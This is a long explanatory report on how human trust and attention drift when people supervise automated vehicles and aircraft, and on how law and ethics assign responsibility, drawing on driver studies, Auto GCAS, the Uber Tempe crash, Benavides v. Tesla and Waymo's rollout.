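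In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled. These drivers were at first more careful with the automation than without it, but two weeks later they were less careful, as one would expect if their trust grew with each uneventful trip.

The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The 24.7% figure comes from about 36 minutes of driving by all of group B. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of distraction in that group rose by a factor of 4.4, but the true factor could plausibly be anything from 1.2 to 16. In group A, the overall increase could have been due to chance, though the increase in activities such as eating and grooming was probably not.

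Group C used the system far more and was distracted about a third of the time from the start. The researchers had recruited people for this group who drove more on motorways, and their cars had newer software with more insistent warnings. Groups A and B had been trained mainly on the system's limits, while group C was told about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Any of these differences could explain the results. Since the training may have mattered, the delivery company might begin its supervisor's training with the robots' mistakes.

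IIHS's summary of the study, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The table supports this only for group C. On averages weighted by hours driven, group A was distracted for about 11% of its driving time with Pilot Assist and 14% without, and group B for about 11% and 12%. The summary correctly reports the change between the two fortnights, which is the more interesting result.

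Ratios can also make a small change sound large. IIHS's announcement *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first reported that the Volvo drivers in group A became 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS raised this to 17 times after correcting errors in how analysts had coded the video. In the later analysis by Reagan and colleagues, the share of time these drivers spent with both hands off the wheel while using Pilot Assist rose from 0.5% to 6.2%.

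In the second study, *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) looked at what happens when a car prompts its driver to pay attention. They gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked for attention by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it sensed none, it displayed a silent message and a flashing light, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and stopped steering for the rest of the trip.

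The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, of which 98% went no further than the first stage. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per thousand miles, while the rate of alerts that escalated fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per thousand miles. The drivers had learned to respond before the sounds began. But in the seconds around a first-stage alert, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and they looked away from the road more.

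Drivers had learned how to stop the alerts, which they could do without paying attention. Most nudged the wheel, and in 3% of cases they used a knee or another part of the body. In about half of the first-stage alerts with clear enough video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel, as the system asked, but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect.

None of this shows how many crashes the distraction caused, since a group of 29 drivers will seldom have a crash in a month. IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, though some distraction might be acceptable if it prevented enough of them. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without any crash avoidance systems. But the apparent benefit was the same on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the feature, so something else about the cars or their owners probably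 explains it.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on driver attention as mixed. Some studies reported that drivers look away from the road much more when the automation is on, while others did not. The month-long studies suggest that study length may be one reason, because a researcher who had observed groups A and B for only two weeks would have concluded that Pilot Assist made drivers more attentive.

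### A system that fighter pilots came to trust

The run-time guard that rescued the unconscious F-16 student over Arizona is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground because of disorientation, distraction or loss of consciousness. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such accidents account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of them.

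The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, from the aircraft's manufacturer, reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page has a date, so the larger number may be more recent. The US Air Force has since adopted the system on the F-35. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will start installing it on two types of jet.

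A count of saves shows that the guard works when pilots need it. Pilots also need to know how often it fails to act and how often it takes over needlessly to judge how far they should trust it. Needless takeovers worried the designers, because a fighter pilot who is flying low on purpose does not want the aircraft to pull up by itself. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, describes a requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. According to Defence Blog, the system works in the background without any action from the pilot, who can override it.

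Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied how test pilots came to trust Auto GCAS. They link that trust to the small number of nuisance activations, for which the developers had set a budget, and to how the programme demonstrated and verified the system's reliability. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) looked at the engineers and reached the compatible conclusion that engineers and test pilots worked closely and wanted the same things, and that the way they designed and tested the system helped pilots trust it to the right degree.

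An online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots found that their trust in the system depended on their own characteristics, what they had learned about it and the situation. This matters because operational pilots, unlike test pilots, had no say in the design. But both groups only reported their attitudes, and these studies did not measure whether pilots who trust the system fly closer to the ground.

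### How trust falls and recovers

People quickly lose trust in automation after its first error, which researchers call the first-failure effect, and in laboratory studies that trust recovers only slowly. In a recent driving-simulator experiment, drivers reported significantly less trust in questionnaires after the automation failed silently by following the car ahead too closely.

Trust can rise just as easily on very little evidence. Thirty people with no experience of Level 3 automation tried a Mercedes with Drive Pilot on a German motorway, and their trust rose significantly after the first drive. Even a car with a serious fault would probably complete one drive without incident.

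If mistakes happen at random, a supervisor who sees one after a long run of good crossings has reason to be somewhat more careful, but not to switch the robot off for good. Suppose she has watched 499 good crossings and the robot makes a mistake on the 500th. By the statistics in the earlier sections, 500 clean crossings would have let her be 95% confident that the robot fails less than about 0.6% of the time. With one failure in 500, that limit rises to about 0.95%.

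The answer changes if she learns why the robot failed. If low sun blinded its camera, she should stop trusting it at crossings in low sun, where it may fail repeatedly, but keep trusting it at noon. Her trust should return once somebody has fixed the camera and tested it in low sun, however long that takes. An apology from the company or three weeks of cloudy weather should not restore her trust.

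Experienced operators can lose trust in one machine without losing trust in the others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes an experiment in which fighter pilots worked with several simulated drones, one of them unreliable. The unreliable drone took more mental effort to manage but did not reduce the pilots' trust in the others. Joseph Lyons, who also studied the Auto GCAS pilots, told PsyPost that this was only one study and needed repeating. Continued trust in the other drones can also be misplaced, because if they all share the same software, a fault in one is a reason to suspect the rest.

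Flight tests may eventually show how trust changes over years. Wang (2025) examines data from over 200 hours of test flights between 2021 and 2023 in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. Wang criticises models that treat trust as fixed by a list of factors, because changes in those factors alter people's trust, the amount of trust they require and their behaviour.

### Why trust matched performance in some cases

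The pilots' trust in Auto GCAS seems to have followed the system's record, while many of the drivers relied on partial automation more than its makers allowed. Fighter pilots are more highly trained than commuters, which probably explains part of the difference. The two groups also had very different jobs and feedback.

A fighter pilot flies the aircraft while Auto GCAS supervises. However much the pilot comes to trust the system, flying still provides practice and a reason to look outside. In a partially automated car these roles are reversed. The car drives and the person has to watch it, so the more the person trusts the car, the less motive they have to watch.

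The pilot also finds out quickly about one kind of mistake, because an unnecessary pull-up interrupts the flight. A driver who looks at a phone for five seconds on a quiet motorway learns that nothing happened. After a thousand repetitions this is very persuasive, but it is almost no evidence of what will happen when a lorry has stopped ahead. The only regular feedback in the Tesla came from the attention alerts, which taught the drivers when to expect an alert. Paying someone to watch is not enough to solve the problem. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away.

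The comparison is limited because researchers measured the pilots' trust by asking them and the drivers' by filming them. In a survey, the Tesla drivers might have described themselves as attentive, and hidden cameras in cockpits might have revealed habits that pilots do not report.

The delivery robots' supervisor is in a position closer to the driver's. She watches machines that seldom fail, and nothing happens when she looks away. The company should expect her attention to decline and check whether it has.

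### Which remedies have a measured effect

The Tesla study suggests that reminders have some effect, but mainly on behaviour that the car can sense. Escalated alerts became rarer, and the car locked drivers out of Autopilot nine times in the first week but once in the fourth. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so this fall may largely reflect a single person's learning. The study also had no group without reminders, so it cannot show how attentive the drivers would have been without them. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would measure something closer to attention than force on the wheel does, but neither of the month-long studies tested a system that used one.

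Giving people more to do may also help. Some cars switch the automation off whenever the driver steers, while others let the driver adjust the steering and then carry on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose cars allow steering adjustments were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. The difference is large, but it is based on what owners said they would do, and people who choose different makes of car may differ in other ways.

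Training has mixed results. In one study, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, while other training in aviation did reduce student pilots' errors of omission. Experience of actual failures looks more promising than a lecture. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found in 2008 that people who had met failures of an automated aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, although this did not eliminate the problem. Onnasch and colleagues looked for the same effect in their 18 experiments but found that none had used such training. Nobody seems to know how long the benefit lasts, so the delivery company should repeat the practice regularly. Its supervisor could steer a robot by hand through the test course once a week.

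Planted test cases give supervisors more to catch when real faults are rare. Laboratory studies have found that people become much less complacent when a system's reliability varies than when it stays constant, which suggests that regular surprises help. Airport security services already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The delivery company could show its supervisor a recording of a robot heading for wet concrete and see whether she presses the stop button. With 20 such recordings and two real problems a month, she would have 22 things to catch instead of two.

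The tests would also measure her performance, which the company could hardly do from real faults alone, because at two a month it would take ten months to collect twenty. Even then, if she caught 18 of the twenty, the best estimate of her success rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The company therefore has to combine several months of tests before deciding that she has become better or worse.

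She may also learn to recognise the recordings, as the Tesla drivers learned to satisfy the steering sensor. If she catches 95% of the planted cases and misses half of the real ones, the planted cases are too easy or too obviously planted. To keep the recordings from becoming familiar or too easy, the company can make new ones from recent near misses and vary when they appear. It also has to keep the real robots safe during a test, for example by having them wait at the kerb for the few seconds it lasts.

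A more drastic remedy is to give the supervisor less to watch. The guard can handle sudden obstacles, and the robots can stop and ask her to choose a route whenever roadworks block the pavement. She then practises making decisions throughout the day, on real streets, with the controls she would need in an emergency. Deliveries take longer, and the company needs enough staff to answer promptly. Someone must also still watch for robots that are in trouble but don't ask for help.

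## Who answers for the system at each layer

When a robot gets into trouble without asking for help and its supervisor does not notice, she is the easiest person to blame. She may not deserve it, and even if she does, somebody else may have to pay for the damage. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The accident on Mill Street, where a robot halted for a plastic bag and a bus passenger broke her wrist, involves all four:

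- Causal responsibility means contributing to an outcome. The robot contributed to the injury, and so did the bus driver who braked.
- Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a job. The supervisor has a duty to watch the robots, and a named engineer has a duty to approve each software update.
- Legal responsibility means having to pay compensation, obey an order or accept punishment.
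- Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame.

A person or machine can have one kind of responsibility without the others. The robot helped cause the injury, but it cannot deserve blame or pay a hospital bill. The company may owe the passenger money because of an employee's mistake, even if its managers did nothing wrong. An engineer who approves an update without reading it has neglected her duty, even if the update is harmless.

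### When nobody seems to deserve the blame

People usually deserve blame for harm only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. A driver whose brakes fail without warning lacks control, and a nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug from a mislabelled bottle lacks knowledge. A driver who has ignored a brake warning light for a month has neither excuse.

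In the 2004 paper that named the responsibility gap, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes no one can justly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. A manufacturer normally answers for a machine because it decides how the machine will behave, and an operator answers for using it against the instructions. But a machine that learns from experience may follow rules that no programmer wrote and nobody can read, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control it. In 2007, Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons and concluded that neither the programmer, the commander nor the machine could fairly be held responsible for a war crime the machine committed.

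An older difficulty, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, arises even in systems that do not learn. Suppose a robot brakes late because two programmers left an outdated braking figure in its software, a tester never tried a wet kerb and a manager brought the launch forward. Each made a small mistake, and none knew about the others' mistakes. An investigator could understand the accident completely and still find nobody whose own mistake was serious enough to explain it.

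After such an accident, people tend to blame the nearest operator, even if that person had little control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who observed this pattern, called the operator's role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In this case the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Early accounts emphasised the operators' errors, but a light on their control panel had gone out when a valve received the command to close, even though the valve was stuck open.

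Ryan and colleagues use a related term, "liability sink", for an operator who takes the blame for the output of an AI system she did not create and may not understand. The delivery company's supervisor would be a liability sink if her contract made her answerable for every collision, including those that happened within half a second.

### Assigning roles before an accident

Ryan and colleagues propose a way of finding such problems in advance. Every entry in their model has the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O". The actor can be a person, an organisation or an AI system, and the occurrence can be a decision, an action or an omission. A team of specialists first lists the actors involved in operating the system, their tasks, and the resources they use, such as warnings and maps. The team then adds the people who developed those resources, and draws a diagram of who does what,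 who depends on whose work, and who reports to whom.

Next, the team goes through the diagram with a set of guidewords, such as "missing", "late" and "overloaded", and asks what would happen if each one applied. The technique comes from the chemical industry, where engineers use similar words to think of ways in which a process could go wrong. The delivery company might find the following:

| Layer | Task and who has it now | Guideword | Problem | Change |
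|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time guard | An engineer supplies the braking figure | Incorrect | The figure is right only for dry ground | The same engineer must measure wet braking before each winter |
| Route planner | A supplier updates the planner | Missing | Nobody has to retest the planner with the guard | A named test engineer must approve the combination |
| Supervisor | She watches three robots and answers their requests | Overloaded | Two robots ask for help while the third is crossing | Robots must wait at the kerb while she is busy |
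| Supervisor | She intervenes when a robot warns her | Late | The warning comes when the robot is already in the road | The robot must ask before it leaves the kerb |
| Company | The operations manager and the chief engineer can both restart the fleet | Conflict | One restarts it while the other is investigating | Only the chief engineer can end a safety stop |
| City | The company decides which incidents to report | Misassigned | The company has a reason to report few | The city's engineer decides, using the raw logs |

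This exercise makes it harder to give the supervisor a task merely because she is last in the chain, but the company can still misuse it. In the second example from Ryan and colleagues, an AI tool predicts whether patients with diabetes will develop complications. The team found that poor training data and hidden software bugs could lead to wrong predictions, and several of its remedies relied on the doctor to notice these errors. The doctor then had more to check in each consultation. Ryan and colleagues recognise that this may add to the doctor's burden of risk instead of reducing it, so a company should also count how many of its remedies rely on the same person.

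So far, the main support for the method is expert and peer review, along with the missing tasks it revealed in the diabetes example. Nobody has shown that it prevents accidents. The method also lacks firm criteria for deciding when someone is morally accountable, so two teams could draw the same diagram and disagree about whom to blame.

### Measuring a person's influence

A list of roles shows what a person is supposed to do, but not how much difference she makes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a measure of this. Let Z be the final outcome, such as whether a robot crosses the road, and let Y be everything that the automated part has sensed, concluded and proposed. The person's share of causal responsibility is

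Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

H stands for entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is. It is the negative of the sum of p log₂ p over all possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each outcome. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains once Y is known. In the model, only the person's decision can account for that remaining uncertainty. A share of 0 means the automation completely determines the outcome, and a share of 1 means the outcome is independent of the automation.

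Suppose a robot proposes crossing half the time and waiting half the time, and the supervisor makes the final decision. She follows its proposal in 95% of cases, whichever it is. Overall, the robot crosses half the time, so H(Z) is 1. For someone who knows the proposal, the uncertainty is

−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29

Her share is therefore about 29%. It is larger than 5% because the formula measures how unpredictable her decisions make the outcome, not how often she overrides the robot. If she follows the proposal in 99% of cases, her share falls to 8%.

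Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that labels objects as targets or non-targets, while a person decides whether to fire. They assume the person acts rationally and knows how good the system is. If the system is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from non-targets, on a standard measure of sensitivity, the person's share of responsibility is below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero, although the person can overrule every recommendation. They conclude that a demand to keep a human in the loop can be misleading, because the human may make the final decision but have hardly any influence.

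The person's share can be higher if the person and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. In one comparison, where the system was three times as sensitive as the person, a large disagreement raised the person's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. The person relied less on the recommendations because they reflected the designers' priorities.

A person's share does not measure how well they decide. A supervisor who ignores the robot and tosses a coin at every crossing has a share of 100%. One who overrides the robot only in the 5% of cases where it is wrong has the same 29% share as one who overrides it in a random 5%. A supervisor who judges every crossing correctly has a share of zero if the robot does too, even though she would have stopped any mistake it made.

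The model also leaves out time, so a supervisor with half a second to decide gets the same score as one with a minute. It assumes that the person and the machine do not change, which is doubtful for someone who becomes less attentive over a month. The score is an average over many decisions, so it cannot settle who caused a particular crash. The delivery company could use it to compare two designs, for example to see whether a separate camera view gives the supervisor more influence, but a court should not use it to divide damages.

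### How three sets of rules divide responsibility

Lawmakers and officials can assign responsibility without measuring anyone's influence. Britain, the European Union and the US Defense Department have done so in different ways.

| Rules | Who answers for the system | Who answers for its use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The authorised self-driving entity | The licensed operator if no one on board is in charge; otherwise the user-in-charge, for limited duties | Law since May 2024; in 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027 |
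| EU AI Act | The provider | The deployer | Law since 2024, but the main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Developers, and the senior officials who approve the weapon | Commanders and operators | Internal policy, in a version issued in January 2023 |

The British Act departs most clearly from ordinary driving law. The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that a car continues to drive safely and legally by itself. The user-in-charge is a person in the car who could drive it but does not have to while the self-driving feature is on. Prosecutors cannot charge that person over how the car drives itself. This protection ends if the car signals the user to take over and the user does not do so in the time allowed. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If a journey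 has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems.

The Act also requires a company to name an individual responsible for the safety information it gives the authorities. The company and that individual can both be prosecuted if the information is false or incomplete. Under an earlier law, from 2018, the insurer pays victims first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, so victims do not have to wait for a court to decide who was at fault.

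Under the EU AI Act, the provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its work. For high-risk systems, the provider has to manage risks, document the design, write instructions and monitor the system after sale. The deployer has to follow the instructions, keep logs and supervise the system. If the system becomes dangerous, the deployer has to stop using it and tell the provider. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If the delivery company bought its robots and retrained their planner, it could become a provider without intending to.

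The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

The AI Act does not determine who compensates an injured person. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

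Directive 3000.09 requires the designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise, direct or operate such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war. Senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before the forces use it, unless it is exempt. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships are exempt, for example. A deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

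The directive puts senior people's names on the decision to use a weapon, which makes it harder to blame only the soldier who operated it. But it sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate", so an officer could approve every target and still, by Douer and Meyer's measure, have almost no influence over which targets the weapon attacks. The directive is also an instruction within a government department, so it gives victims no right to compensation.

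### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she had spent about a third of the journey looking down.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. It changed its classification several times and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software recognised that a collision was imminent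 but held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added so that false alarms would not cause sudden stops. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving. The previous autumn, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers seldom checked the recordings.

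The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with their declining attention as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg, who had drugs in her system, had crossed outside a crosswalk.

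The legal outcomes were much more one-sided than the findings, as the comparison by Ryan and colleagues shows:

| Finding | Who had the task | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The driver did not watch the road | Vasquez | She pleaded guilty to endangerment |
| Nobody adequately monitored the driver's attention | Uber | No court tested it |
| The risk assessment was inadequate | Uber | No court tested it |
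| The car's own emergency braking was off | Uber | No court tested it |
| The company's safety culture was weak | Uber | No court tested it |
| Government oversight was weak | State and federal regulators | None |

In 2019, prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court, which Ryan and colleagues call a missed opportunity to test civil liability. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2023 and received three years' probation.

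Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, she knew her job was to watch the road, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She therefore deserved some blame. But managers at Uber chose to put one person in the car, leave the recordings unwatched and delay the braking. They had more time to think about those choices than Vasquez had to react, and people had known for decades that attention declines when machines seldom fail. The outcome was unfair mainly because a court punished only her.

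Ryan and colleagues are more cautious about blaming Uber for the poor risk assessment. Staff worked under heavy pressure and felt unable to raise safety concerns, so the failure may not have been fully voluntary. Hardly any of the people who made the decisions are named in the public record, which is another case of the problem of many hands. The problem would have been smaller if Uber had needed a senior manager's signature to remove the second person from the car, just as a weapon needs senior sign-off under Directive 3000.09.

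### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee settled with the victims separately. Their case against Tesla went to trial after the judge ruled that a jury could reasonably find Autopilot defective, an opinion covered in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and should have monitored their attention more closely. The NTSB had recommended both measures to manufacturers in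 2017.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was just over $42 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others. Tesla's total was roughly four times the $60 million settlement that the victims' lawyers had offered before trial, according to Fortune (2025).

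The jury's percentages divide fault, not physical causes. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that the crash would not have happened if McGee had been paying attention. A jury could accept that and still find that a better design would have prevented the crash. Two failures can each be necessary for an accident, so a third of the fault does not mean a third of the influence in Douer and Meyer's sense.

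It also mattered that the victims were bystanders, because in most American states a driver who was 67% at fault for his own injuries would have collected nothing from Tesla.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been watching the road. Tesla said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the collision, and that punishing a manufacturer because a reckless driver overrides a safety feature would discourage new safety features. It also objected that the jury had heard prejudicial claims about Tesla's handling of the crash data, although the judge had rejected an accusation of bad faith. If the judge refused both requests, Tesla wanted the punitive damages cut to at most three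 times its share of the compensatory damages, or about $127 million.

The argument about the accelerator is strong against the claim that Autopilot should have braked, but weaker against the claim that Autopilot should not have been available on that road. McGee might have watched the road more carefully if he had known he was driving without it. The jury could only estimate what he would have done, and Tesla argued that the expert testimony on this point was speculative.

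Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported Tesla and warned that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products. In November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to overturn the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court could uphold the jury's division of fault, order a new trial or reject Tesla's liability, so the 33% is not yet a settled precedent.

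### Would newer rules have helped?

The British Act would not have protected either driver. Autopilot needed a driver who watched the road, so it would not qualify as self-driving, and McGee would have been an ordinary driver. Vasquez was testing a system that nobody had authorised as self-driving, so she would normally have counted as the driver too. The Act protects people whom the law allows to stop watching the road, but McGee and Vasquez had to watch and did not. The Act also restricts marketing that could mislead drivers into thinking a car can drive itself, which is relevant to one of the complaints about the name "Autopilot".

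The EU AI Act's division of duties between provider and deployer has a different weakness, because it does not count people who use a system privately as deployers. Cars mostly come under separate EU laws, but if the Act's roles were applied to these cases, Uber would have been both provider and deployer, and could not have passed the blame to another company. In Florida, Tesla would have been the provider, but there would have been no deployer. Only the driver, who was looking for his phone, would have been left to supervise the system and act on problems.

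### Is the gap real?

Sceptics argue that responsibility gaps come from allocating responsibility poorly. The philosopher Daniel Tigard wrote in 2021 that there is no "techno-responsibility gap", because people have several ways of holding one another responsible and can adapt them to new machines. Both crashes partly support this view. Nobody had predicted exactly how Uber's software would misclassify Herzberg, but people had chosen to discard the record of her movement and delay the braking. Tesla did not know that McGee would drop his phone, but a manufacturer can expect that some drivers will.

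The same point weakens Matthias's argument about prediction. A company that uses a neural network knowing it misses one pedestrian in 10,000 has chosen to accept that rate, even though it cannot predict which pedestrian the network will miss. A law can also make the company pay the passenger with the broken wrist without anyone deciding who deserved blame.

Compensation doesn't always settle who is to blame. Ryan and colleagues note that it may be unfair to hold developers responsible for an accident if they took every reasonable precaution, and it can be hard to tell whether they did because good practice for machine learning is still unsettled. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe a highly autonomous robotic surgeon that removes a healthy organ by mistake. The hospital's insurer could pay the patient, but the patient may also want to know who did wrong, and it's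 possible that nobody did. The philosopher Lauritz Munch and colleagues see some value in such gaps in responsibility, because they spare individuals from unfair blame.

The two crashes cannot show how common real gaps are, because both involved a distracted person and a company that had ignored known risks. Such cases are easier to prosecute or sue over than cases in which everybody was careful. On this evidence, poor allocation of responsibility explains much of what people call the responsibility gap, but a smaller gap in moral blame probably remains for failures that careful people could not have foreseen.

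Suppose the delivery company has tested its robots thoroughly, and one of them still hits a child because her dinosaur costume looks nothing like its training images. The company should pay, and perhaps nobody deserves blame. But if a robot hits a second child in a costume the following month, the company can no longer say it didn't know. A particular person can be blamed for the second collision only if they had the job of investigating the first and the authority to keep the robots indoors until the company had fixed the problem.

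## What driverless taxis show about staged expansion

Robotaxi companies often discover faults on public roads and have to fix them while their fleets keep growing. Three American companies have moved from cars with a safety driver to cars with nobody at the wheel, and their rollouts are the largest public test of staged release. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has expanded for years. Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped driverless service after a crash in 2023 and never resumed it. Tesla started later and has published much less.

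### How fast Waymo grew

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and for years every car had a safety driver. Waymo started driving without one in a Phoenix suburb in 2017. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), dates Waymo's public robotaxi service to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco and 2023 in Los Angeles. The service later expanded to Austin and Atlanta.

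Victor, Kusano and colleagues, in *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system*, reported no injuries in the first million driverless miles. According to Waymo, the total had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total for the end of 2025, and Teoh and colleagues give the earlier figures. Together, these figures show how large each step was compared with all the miles driven before it.

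| Period | Driverless miles in the period | All earlier driverless miles | Size of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 40 million | About 10 million | 4 times |
| 2025 | About 121 million | About 50 million | 2.4 times |
| January to June 2026 | About 101 million | About 171 million | 0.6 times |

Waymo has been expanding in smaller steps relative to its experience. If it drives as far in the second half of 2026 as in the first, its distance for the year will be about 1.2 times the total from all earlier years.

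The steps look much larger for a single city. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars drove 140,000 driverless miles in 2023 and 5.03 million in 2024, 36 times as many. Whether that was reckless depends on how much of what the cars had learned in Phoenix still applied. Much of it apparently did, since their crash rate in Los Angeles in 2024 was 1.19 per million miles, against 3.93 for human drivers.

The first months in a new city can provide too little data to show whether driverless taxis are safer than human drivers. In Austin in 2024, Waymo had two crashes in about 560,000 miles. That is a rate of 3.60 per million miles, slightly worse than the human rate of 3.48, but with so few crashes the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.4 to 13. By June 2026, after 21 million miles, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin than its human benchmark.

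Waymo expanded to new cities before it expanded to new road types and weather. It did not open freeway trips to the public until November 2025, and its crash comparison still covers only surface streets because it has too few freeway miles. The cities in the comparison get hardly any snow, so the results don't measure how safely the cars drive in it.

### What happens before a new version drives

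Waymo uses a safety framework to decide whether each new combination of software and hardware may carry passengers. Engineers test it in three layers: the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operations around it, such as remote help. Each test has acceptance criteria, and Waymo holds a readiness review to decide whether the results justify a release.

A safety case is a way to examine whether that process is good enough. Its top claim is that the system presents no unreasonable risk, and its writers break this claim down into hazards, criteria and evidence. Crash statistics provide a check after release. If a version passed every test but crashed more than expected, the tests might be at fault as well as the car.

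Some of the evidence comes from simulation. Waymo compares how well its system avoids collisions with how well a model driver would who is sober and always looking at the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average motorist. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

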